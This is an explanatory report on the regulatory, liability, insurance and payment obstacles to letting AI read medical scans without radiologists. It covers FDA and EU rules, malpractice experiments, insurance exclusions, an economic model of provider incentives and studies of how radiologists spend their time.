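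Software that drafts the whole report from the image needs authorisation, and three developers have taken a first step. In 2026 each received a breakthrough designation, which gives a promising device closer contact with FDA and priority in review:

- Cognita received one in March for a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology. Its parent company cites preliminary data showing an 18 percent gain in efficiency, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*.
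- Aidoc received one in June for First Read, which would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.
- Harrison.ai received one in November for software that also uses earlier scans and the patient's history. In a small pilot, showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49 percent, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

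Companies can't sell a device on the basis of a designation alone, because a designation is not a clearance. Harrison.ai states that its drafting software is for investigational use only. It also reports that just 16 percent of devices with the designation have reached the market, though the share will rise as FDA decides on recent ones. The companies' own efficiency figures are much less reliable than the 15.5 percent saving that Huang and colleagues measured in daily use.

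All three products assist a radiologist, who approves the report. Their clearance could still reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs if the drafts let each radiologist read many more scans.

### Rules that require a doctor

Even if the FDA authorised a program to report normal chest X-rays without human review, an American hospital that wanted to stop showing those X-rays to doctors would still face several other rules.

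Medicare pays separately for taking a scan and for interpreting it. Its regulations treat the interpretation as a physician's service and require a written report for the patient's record. To take part in Medicare, hospitals must also have the radiologist or other practitioner who interprets a scan sign the report. The FDA cannot waive either rule. Medicare can make exceptions, as it did when it began paying for autonomous tests for diabetic eye disease, but that took a new billing code and a separate decision.

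State law is another obstacle. Each state allows only licensed people to practise medicine, which includes diagnosis, and software can't hold a licence. FDA regulates the software, while state medical boards regulate the people who use it. A hospital that let software diagnose patients on its own could be accused of practising medicine without a licence, even if FDA had authorised the software for that use.

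Hospitals also have their own process, called credentialing, for deciding who may read scans. They verify a doctor's training, licence and record, then grant specific privileges. They have no equivalent process for a program, so a hospital would have to rewrite its rules and decide who answers for the program's reports.

Mammography has the strictest rule, and FDA enforces it. Under a 1992 federal law, a qualified doctor must interpret every mammogram, and the report must carry that doctor's name. To stay qualified, the doctor has to read at least 960 mammograms every two years. Even if FDA authorised an autonomous mammography program under its device rules, it would still have to cite a clinic that used the program without a doctor.

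Some experts would replace this patchwork with a licence for the AI itself. Wachter, Emanuel and a colleague published such a proposal in 2026, which the FDA cited in its August paper. Ten years earlier, Emanuel and Obermeyer had predicted that machines would displace much of radiologists' work.

Outside mammography, most of these rules require a doctor but not specifically a radiologist. Emergency doctors already interpret some X-rays themselves, and Medicare's conditions let a hospital's medical staff decide which scans need a radiologist's expertise. Good enough AI could let other doctors read more scans, which would reduce the need for radiologists even if a human still signed off on every scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) asked the FDA to clearly define the roles of the "qualified end user" of such software. How strictly regulators define that role could matter as much to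 radiologists as whether regulators allow AI to read scans autonomously.

### Europe

In the European Union, a medical device needs CE marking. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must submit its evidence to a notified body, a private or public organisation that governments authorise to certify devices. The manufacturer doesn't have to find an equivalent product already on sale, so a new intended use doesn't require a different approval route. This may be one reason autonomous products for X-rays appeared in Europe first. In September 2026, the German company Vara received certification for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist in 32 countries, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

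The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign competent staff to oversee them, and the Act says those staff should be aware of automation bias. These rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

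The Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, but it does not require a doctor to look at every scan. A hospital could arguably comply by having radiologists check a sample of the AI's reports and giving them the power to switch it off. How regulators and courts will interpret the requirement for autonomous reading is still uncertain.

Older European rules may be a bigger obstacle. A 2013 directive on radiation safety requires a doctor or other authorised health professional to take clinical responsibility for every medical X-ray or CT scan, and that responsibility includes evaluating the result. Member states decide what this means in practice. Many national screening programmes also require two radiologists to read each mammogram. A CE mark lets Vara sell its software in all 32 countries, but each country's health system decides whether the software can replace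 a reader.

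## Liability and insurance

A hospital allowed to let AI read scans alone would still need to know who pays when the AI misreads one. Today, liability usually falls first on the radiologist who signed the report.

### Who can be sued

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. For a radiologist, the standard is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. Missing a tumour is not negligent in itself, because competent radiologists miss some too.

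The patient can also sue the hospital, which is liable for the negligence of its employees and sometimes of outside doctors whom patients reasonably take to be its staff. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, such as letting an incompetent doctor practise there. A patient could similarly argue that a hospital was negligent in buying a bad AI program, but courts have hardly considered this argument.

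Suing the maker is harder. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, studied 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and patients often lose if they can show only that the output was wrong, not what design flaw caused the error. Even the developer of a neural network may not know the cause. But FDA clearance gives makers little protection. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, but it allowed such claims over a device cleared through 510(k), the route most imaging AI takes.

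One of the cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, shows how a doctor's review can protect the software's developer. Heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, the doctors accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial because they arguably should have questioned the software or found the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software's licence left the final decision to the doctors, a defence that the developer of an autonomous product could not use.

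In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, predicted that in most AI cases patients would sue the doctor involved, as they have done over electronic health records. The makers of those records systems have faced very few suits.

### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

Suppose a radiologist reads a head CT with the help of a program that looks for bleeding. If the radiologist follows the program when it is right or overrides it when it is wrong, the report is correct and there is nothing to sue over.

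If a radiologist follows a program that is wrong and the patient is harmed, blaming the software is a poor defence, because the court will ask whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the mistake.

If a radiologist overrides a program that was right, the patient's lawyer can use the program's finding as additional evidence. Radiologists accused of missing an abnormality often argue that it is obvious only in hindsight. According to the radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, this was already hard to explain to a jury because jurors can see the abnormality themselves once someone has pointed it out. The argument is even harder to make when a program flagged the abnormality on the day of the scan.

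Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered a more general case, in which the AI may also recommend something other than usual care. If a program suggests an unusual dose of a drug and the doctor gives the usual one, the doctor is normally safe from liability even if the unusual dose would have worked better, because the usual dose is the standard of care. A doctor who gives the unusual dose and harms the patient is probably liable, even though the AI recommended it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes their conclusion that the "safest" way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool". Doctors therefore have little legal reason to follow AI advice that would improve on usual care.

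A hospital that let AI read scans alone would depart from the usual practice of having a radiologist read them. A patient's lawyer could cite that departure in a lawsuit over any mistake, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the radiologists it replaced.

Usual practice can change, though. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, note that some autonomous AI already counts as standard care for diabetic eye disease. (One of them, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company that makes IDx-DR.) *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* raises the possibility that courts will eventually find doctors negligent for not using an accurate tool. The 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups held by Gerke's team generally did not regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected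 it to become so, according to Medical Economics (2025).

### Experiments with mock jurors

Price and colleagues reasoned from legal doctrine, but American juries decide whether a doctor's decision was reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) turned the drug-dose example into an experiment. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which a cancer patient was harmed, then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

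| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, doctor followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, doctor overrode | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, doctor followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, doctor overrode | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

According to the 2019 analysis, a doctor who ignored the AI's unusual advice and gave the usual dose should have been safe from liability. But mock jurors in 2020 rated that doctor slightly lower than one who had followed the AI, and those in 2023 rated the two about the same. All three groups of jurors were harder on a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the usual dose and gave a different one. Among Americans, that penalty shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies, so its size is uncertain.

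Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested cases closer to a radiologist's work. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

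In the brain-bleed case, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share rose to nearly 75 percent when the AI had found the bleed, and fell to 50 percent when the AI had missed it too, though chance could explain the drop. Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and they learned how often a scan it cleared turned out to be abnormal.

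In a second experiment, published in March 2026, all 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. The share was 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing it.

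Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice should reduce liability but takes longer. The programs that save the most time draft a report before the radiologist has formed an opinion, so a hospital that wanted the legal protection of an independent first reading would lose much of the time saved.

The radiologist could also avoid the risk by agreeing with the AI whenever it flags something. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warned that patients would then pay for unnecessary follow-up scans and worry about them. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason radiologists in the study of lung clots rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time, although the study did not measure that fear.

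Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could matter. Jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before deciding, and most claims settle before a jury hears them. But lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

### One fault, many patients

Malpractice insurers can cope with radiologists' mistakes because those mistakes are largely independent. One radiologist's error does not make a colleague in another city miss a tumour, but a software fault, like the bad update in the earlier example, affects every hospital using that software at once.

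Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 radiologists, each with a 2 percent chance per year of a mistake that costs $500,000. It can expect 20 claims a year, totaling $10 million. Now suppose one program does all the reading instead, with a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that injures 2,000 patients before anyone notices. At $500,000 per patient, the fault would cost $1 billion, so the expected loss is again $10 million a year.

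| | 1,000 radiologists | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | Nothing |
| Loss in the worst year of a hundred | About $15 million | $1 billion |

An insurer charging $12 million a year would make a good profit insuring the radiologists, but if it insured the program instead, it would need 83 years of premiums to pay for one fault.

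Insurers cover disasters that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes, by capping payouts, holding large reserves and buying insurance of their own. But they also have long records of storms, and there is no such record for radiology AI. If the chance of a fault were 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the fair premium would double, yet ten years without a fault would be likely in either case (82 and 90 percent, respectively). Lawsuits can also take years to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first one over CT came eight years after the technology arrived. An insurer would therefore probably charge a lot for limited cover, and might refuse to offer any.

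### What insurance policies exclude

Mousa says that insurers have largely refused to cover diagnoses made by software alone. According to her, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, with wording such as "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". She does not say which insurers use this clause or how many policies contain it. The law firm Reed Smith repeated her point about insurers without adding evidence.

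Her other example is the "Absolute AI Exclusion" from the insurer Berkley. It is real and very broad, covering "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". But according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, errors and omissions (mistakes in professional services), and the management of benefit plans, a list that does not include medical malpractice.

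Many insurers take their policy wording from standard forms, three of which now exclude generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, though nobody yet knows how many will. The forms apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses for accidents such as a visitor's fall. One removes cover for injuries caused by a company's products, so it could affect the makers of report-drafting software more than the radiologists who use it. Most radiology AI is not generative, so it would fall outside all three exclusions.

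The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, has no exclusion for AI and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a part in a claim, its chief operating officer said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). Some other insurers offer special AI cover to practices that rely heavily on AI. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) reports a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that most policies, across all kinds of insurance, do not specifically address AI.

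A radiologist who uses AI is probably still insured. The same can't be assumed for autonomous reading, where there may be no radiologist to insure and the hospital would have to rely on its own policy or on the AI's maker.

### When the maker pays

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, solved the problem by taking on the liability itself. According to Mousa, the company carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's mistakes, as long as they used it as the label requires. The label requires that the patient be an adult who has never been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease and that the photographs be good enough. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Digital Diagnostics notes with approval that the American Medical Association also wants the makers of autonomous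 AI to manage liability.

The contract works partly because its conditions are easy to check. A clinic knows the patient's age and history, and the software rejects poor photographs. The device also looks for only one disease, so it is usually clear whether a mistake falls within the promise. A CT scan of the abdomen, however, can show hundreds of conditions. If the AI reported the gallstones correctly and missed a rare tumour, the hospital and the maker could argue over whether the label covered that tumour. A promise to pay for every miss would avoid the argument but expose the maker to far more claims.

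A promise to cover the hospital's losses also protects it only as far as the company can pay. In the earlier example, a start-up with $50 million in insurance and savings could pay for 100 of the 2,000 injured patients. Saenz and colleagues expect makers to cap their total liability in the contract, which would leave the hospital with the rest. Hospitals have some bargaining power because many developers are competing for their business. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to demand both indemnity and a minimum level of insurance from developers.

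The arrangement could probably extend to narrow tasks with clear limits, such as reporting normal chest X-rays in adults. For general reading, the maker would need to be a very large company or have insurers willing to share the risk of a fault that could cost $1 billion.

### Has liability stopped anyone?

Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) cites a survey in which doctors' main concern about AI was whether their malpractice insurance would cover it. That year the president of the American Medical Association said that a federal proposal to hold doctors solely liable for relying on an algorithm would be "a market killer", according to an article circulated by AAPM, an association of medical physicists. The remark was a prediction, and the president was lobbying against the proposal.

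Seth goes further in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, calling responsibility the core problem with replacing radiologists, but gives no example of a hospital that held back because of it. Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells software for radiologists. The article replied to Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, who had said his hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". Seth describes hospital leaders like Katz as wanting regulators to allow such replacement, which suggests that these leaders see regulation rather than liability as the obstacle.

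Better evidence would be a hospital that could have used an approved autonomous product but turned it down because no insurer would cover it. American radiology is unlikely to have such a case yet because, as Seth notes, current products are approved only to support a doctor's decision. The juror experiments do not settle the question either. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to AI, but they studied doctors whose hospitals had already adopted it and who still made the final decision.

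In England, a state-run scheme rather than a commercial insurer pays negligence claims against NHS hospitals. Yet British departments, like American ones, mostly use AI to assist radiologists. If insurers' refusals were the main obstacle to letting AI read images alone, English hospitals should have moved well ahead. British rules also require a qualified person to evaluate each X-ray, so the comparison does not rule out liability as an obstacle, but it suggests that removing the insurance problem would not be enough.

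## Who is paid for reading scans, and who gains from AI

Even a hospital with permission to use autonomous reading, and insurance to cover it, would have to consider its income from readings. Much of American medicine runs on fee-for-service, in which insurers pay for each service performed, such as each scan interpreted. A radiology practice can therefore profit from AI that speeds up a reading it still bills for, but it can lose money if AI makes the reading unnecessary.

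### How a reading earns money

Medicare assigns each service a number of relative value units, which are meant to reflect the work and expense involved, and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. For most doctors, this factor will fall from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). Before local adjustments, a reading worth 1.2 units would then bring in about $39 instead of $40.

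Suppose a practice reads 100 scans at $40 each, and the radiologist's time costs it $20 per scan. It receives $4,000 and keeps $2,000. Software that halves the reading time raises the amount it keeps to $3,000, because Medicare pays the same fee however long the report took. Software that reads all 100 scans alone saves the $2,000 in radiologist time, but the practice also loses the $4,000 in fees and keeps nothing, unless someone pays it for the AI's readings.

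The practice loses less if its radiologists have a long enough backlog, because each scan the AI takes over then frees time for another $40 reading. Many American practices probably have such a backlog during the current shortage. A radiologist who reads only one kind of scan has less protection. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg expects that autonomous AI could cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" in her specialty, where employers have recently moved to paying mainly by units of work (Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026)).

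The fees could also move to other doctors. If AI helped a family doctor or a cardiologist interpret scans, that doctor could bill for reading them and would have a reason to order more. In a study of 24.2 million Medicare office visits, the odds of a scan were 188 percent higher when the clinician who ordered it also interpreted it (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging*, 2026). If 10 percent of visits would otherwise lead to a scan, odds that much higher would bring the share to about 24 percent. Some of the difference may arise because doctors who read their own scans see more patients who need one. The research institute behind the study also has ties to the American College of Radiology (ACR), whose members gain when other doctors refer scans to them.

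### Paying extra for CAD

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms was a very good deal for radiologists. They still read the mammogram and collected the usual fee, and from 2001 Medicare paid extra when they used CAD. Within a decade, radiologists used it for about three-quarters of American mammograms, although it did not make their readings more accurate in ordinary clinics. By 2018 Medicare had stopped paying extra.

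The payment may not be the only reason CAD spread, since clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography in those years, which made CAD easier to run. But Medicare paid for the use of CAD whether or not it helped find a cancer. At a round figure of $10 extra per mammogram, a clinic doing 10,000 a year would have received $100,000 for software that had no visible benefit for its patients.

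### What newer tools have to save

Medicare rarely pays extra for newer AI. Hundreds of radiology AI programs have FDA clearance, but only a few have a permanent billing code, according to *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026). The radiologist Lauren Nicola told Hall that the fee for a chest CT already covers finding lung nodules, so Medicare won't create a second code for an algorithm that finds them.

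A developer has a better chance of being paid for a measurement that radiologists did not already make. American hospitals can now bill for software that measures plaque in the coronary arteries, an example given in *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*. According to the same paper, the United States had more than 500 authorised medical AI devices in 2023 but only 16 billable AI procedures.

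When there is no separate payment for using AI, the buyer usually has to recover the cost by saving radiologists' time. AuntMinnie's *Can radiology AI save itself?* argues that AI therefore appeals most to hospitals that employ their radiologists. If an independent practice reads the scans, the hospital may pay for the software while the practice benefits from the faster reading.

An AI application has to save radiologists many hours to justify its price. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts the licence for one application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding installation. A radiologist who earns $540,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $270 an hour, so a $50,000 licence has to save 185 hours a year to pay for itself. At Anzhen Hospital in Beijing, where AI eventually saved 2.7 minutes per chest CT, that would take about 4,100 scans. At Changgung, drafting took no less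 time in the first year, so the savings would not have covered the licence however many scans were read.

The time AI saves is worth money only if the radiologist uses it to read more scans or the hospital can pay for fewer extra shifts. Who keeps the money depends on the contract. If a radiologist on a fixed salary reads 18 percent more scans, the employer gets the extra fees. In *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, Ward describes an opinion piece by Heathcote Ruthven and the radiologist Christoph Agten, who expect most of the gains to go to employers, software vendors and private-equity firms.

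AI can also pay for itself without saving radiologists' time. A systematic review led by Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg, found some of the clearest benefits in software that shortens MRI scans, which lets a hospital scan more patients on the same machine, and in software that tracks overdue follow-ups, which brings patients back for scans the hospital can bill for. But only 1 percent of the 1,879 studies the team considered measured economic outcomes well enough to include, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*. The argument that AI must save radiologists' time to pay for itself applies best to programs that look for things radiologists already get paid to find, as most detection software does.

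### A model of when radiologists gain and lose

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, turn the contrast between faster readings and lost readings into a mathematical model. They calculate how much a provider, such as a radiology practice, gains or loses per case when a payer switches that kind of case to AI:

s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ)

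The symbols mean:

- s(q) is the provider's gain per case compared with care without AI.
- q is the capability of the AI, measured against the difficulty of a typical report. At q = 0, the AI can help with half of all reports.
- b is what the provider saves per case once AI can help with every report.
- θ is the provider's margin on a reading, meaning the fee minus the cost of the radiologist's time.
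- e is the number of paid readings per case that AI will eventually replace, which is at most one.
- δ is how much more capable AI must be to replace a report than to help with it.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(q) is the share of reports easy enough for the AI to help with, and Φ(q − δ) is the smaller share it can write alone.

The first term is therefore the savings from assistance, and the second is the margin lost on readings that no longer happen. In their example, Fooken and colleagues set b = 1/4, e = 1, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, with the fee equal to 1. The proportions are the same as in the practice above, where the AI saves $10 of the radiologist's time on a $40 reading and the margin without AI is $20.

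| Capability (q) | Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can replace | Savings | Lost margin | Gain, s(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

At first, improving the AI mostly adds reports it can help with, so the practice gains. Later, few such reports are left to add, and most of each improvement goes into replacing readings. The practice's gain peaks where the two effects balance, at q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ, or about −0.19. It falls to zero near q = 0.69 and then approaches b − θe, which is −0.25. On a $40 reading, the practice gains at most about $2 per case and eventually loses $10.

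A practice will come to oppose AI only if the margin it eventually loses (θe) exceeds the savings it keeps (b). It may never have reason to oppose software that only takes measurements, which replaces few readings, but opposition starts earlier with software that reports normal X-rays, because it replaces many.

The example assumes that AI halves the cost of the radiologist's time, which is generous. Huang and colleagues measured a saving of 15.5 percent for AI-drafted X-ray reports. If b is 15.5 percent of the time cost, or about 0.08, the gain turns negative near q = −0.9, when AI can replace only 3 percent of reports instead of 38 percent. With savings that small, a practice paid per reading would have reason to oppose AI almost as soon as AI could read any scans alone.

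### How better AI can widen the gap

In the model, a payer such as Medicare chooses the share of cases to switch to AI, and providers influence the choice through lobbying or seats on advisory committees. The payer multiplies the value for patients by a weight, λ, and adds the providers' gain. As a result, it switches more cases than would be best for patients if providers gain from AI, and fewer if they lose.

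With λ = 3/4 and the example's other remaining numbers, the best share for patients and the actual share are both 47 percent at q = 0.69, where providers neither gain nor lose. At q = 2, the best share rises to 52 percent because the AI is better, but the actual share falls to 40 percent because providers lose more from each case. At very high capability, actual use of AI recovers to 46 percent, but the best share reaches 63 percent, so the gap between them keeps growing.

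The payer may also decide how many AI-read scans need a paid report from a doctor. It can then get providers to accept more AI by requiring more of these reports than patients would choose to pay for. In the example, this adds one unnecessary report for every six cases, and patients pay for both the added AI and the extra reports. Fooken and colleagues find that patients in the example would do better if a body that providers can't influence decided how many reports to require.

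This theory has no data behind it. It assumes that fees stay the same as AI improves, that everyone knows how good the AI is, that providers act as one group, and that the practice keeps its savings after the AI takes over, as it might if it ran the AI service itself. If someone else keeps those savings, the radiologists' gain turns negative near q = 0.07 instead of 0.69. The gap could even narrow in a version of the model where complex cases need better AI and the best use of AI spreads to them quickly.

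The margin θ matters most for American radiology today. It is what remains after subtracting what the radiologist's time could earn elsewhere, so it is close to zero when another scan at the same fee is always waiting. In the model, practices therefore have little reason to oppose autonomous reading during a severe shortage. They would have more reason to oppose it if AI became good enough to end the shortage.

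Paying differently can reverse the incentive. A hospital that gets a fixed sum per patient saves money whenever it skips a reading, so it would push for too few human reports. Salaried radiologists lose no fee when AI takes a scan. Fooken and colleagues mention Denmark, where hospital doctors are salaried and researchers used past scans from public hospitals to test autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays. One country proves little, but the model can be tested by checking whether radiologists oppose autonomous AI more strongly where they earn a fee per reading.

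### What the professional bodies asked for

In June 2020 the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the FDA after a workshop on AI in imaging. The two groups supported assistive AI but opposed autonomous reading for the time being, including programs that would pick out normal scans so that no radiologist had to see them. They thought it "unlikely the FDA could provide reasonable assurance" that such programs were safe without stricter testing and monitoring, and called the necessary level of safety "a long way off" (Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology leaders urge proceeding with caution with autonomous AI*).

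Their main reason was that programs often did badly on new groups of patients and on scans from different machines. They cited an ACR survey in which 30 percent of radiologists used AI. Of those who did, 93 percent called its results inconsistent and 95 percent said they would not use it without a doctor checking. *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020) reports that the two bodies wanted developers to test programs on varied data from many sites and list the validated equipment on the label. They also wanted the FDA to monitor products after release, and to wait until hospitals used supervised AI more widely before authorising AI that works alone.

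The letter's safety argument was strong in 2020. Zech and colleagues had shown two years earlier how much a pneumonia program's accuracy could depend on the hospital, and few products had undergone the testing the letter asked for. The survey is weaker evidence because it recorded opinions, not errors. The bodies' members also earned fees from reading these scans, but that does not make their reasons wrong. Fooken and colleagues cite the letter as an example of supporting assistance while opposing autonomy, and they explicitly attribute no motives. Concern for patients and concern for income would both lead to that position.

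The two motives would be easier to tell apart if a product passed the tests the letter described, because radiologists worried only about safety should then accept it. The ACR has not explicitly said that it would. In the ACR's *When the Price of Labor and the Product Diverge*, the new chair of its board wrote in 2026 that AI, used properly, is "less a substitute for radiologists than an enhancer" of the care they give, and that the College was working on billing codes and payment for AI.

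### The dispute over New York's public hospitals

Hospital executives have different interests. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospital system, the largest in the United States, said on 25 March 2026 that hospitals could already replace radiologists with AI if they were willing to get the rules changed. Speaking on a panel organised by Crain's New York Business, he proposed that AI read mammograms first and that radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which he said could bring "major savings" and give more women access to screening. He asked the other hospital chiefs why they should not push New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea "a game-changer" (Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*).

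If AI flagged one mammogram in ten, close to the share that American radiologists recall, Katz's plan would remove 90 percent of the readings. But changing New York's rules would not be enough to allow it, because federal law requires a doctor to interpret every mammogram.

David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital network in New York State, told the panel that when AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This does not show that AI is better than the radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' data, who missed roughly 6 or 7 cancers per 10,000 women, because those women were not all at low risk and so there were more cancers to miss. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, Lubarsky later complained of being misrepresented and said the claim was only that AI is as good as a radiologist at reading essentially negative scans of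 low-risk patients.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that AI companies had duped administrators. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgment but not technology that replaces it. Its members have an interest in the outcome even if they earn no fee per scan, because a hospital that needs fewer readings by radiologists can employ fewer of them.

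Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputed that replacing radiologists with AI would save much. The county system's revenue is largely fixed, so AI can improve its finances only by cutting costs. But radiologists account for less than 1 percent of its $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Seth makes the same point about hospitals in general, where radiologists' salaries are also under 1 percent of operating costs.

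Brunner is right that AI readings would not rescue a public hospital system, but saving tens of millions of dollars a year would still be worthwhile, and a system short of radiologists might value faster results even more. A hospital would save at most 1 percent of its costs, which helps explain why hospitals have not fought harder to change the rules. One that bills for its radiologists' readings would also have to give up those fees or persuade insurers to pay for the AI's readings. A radiology practice could lose most of its income, so it has far more reason to lobby.

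## Radiologists' other tasks and the demand for scans

Even if AI read every scan without a doctor, hospitals might still need many radiologists, because radiologists have other work and doctors may order more scans once reading them is cheaper or faster. Mousa uses both points to explain why radiologists have stayed busy.

### How much of the job is reading

Mousa's figure for reading, 36 percent of a radiologist's time, comes from Vancouver. In the autumn of 2012 a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals and recorded what they did all day, as Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*. The observer watched for about 154 hours, all on day shifts, and left out interventional radiologists because they do so many procedures. Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, gives the full breakdown:

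| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting other doctors, caring for patients | 43.8% |
| Setting protocols for scans | 12.7% |
| Personal time | 7.1% |

Other staff interrupted the radiologists about six times an hour, and about four in five of these conversations immediately affected a patient's care.

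Later studies in American teaching hospitals found that radiologists spent more of their time reading scans. In *Bogged down in the reading room?*, Morton reports that observers shadowed 13 radiologists at a children's hospital in Ohio. The radiologists spent 52 percent of their time interpreting scans and never went more than 20 minutes without an interruption. Long and Sereni studied 16 radiologists at the University of Massachusetts in late 2023 for *Quantification of Non-Relative Value Unit (“non-RVU”) Generating Activities Performed by Academic Radiologists*. These radiologists spent 54 percent of their time on work that earns a fee, which can include procedures as well as reading, and lost another 11 percent to computer problems.

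All these radiologists worked on site. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home, where they see almost no patients and rarely talk to other doctors. Among American radiologists with a say in hiring, the share working remotely rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2022, according to an abstract published by the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS, 2024).

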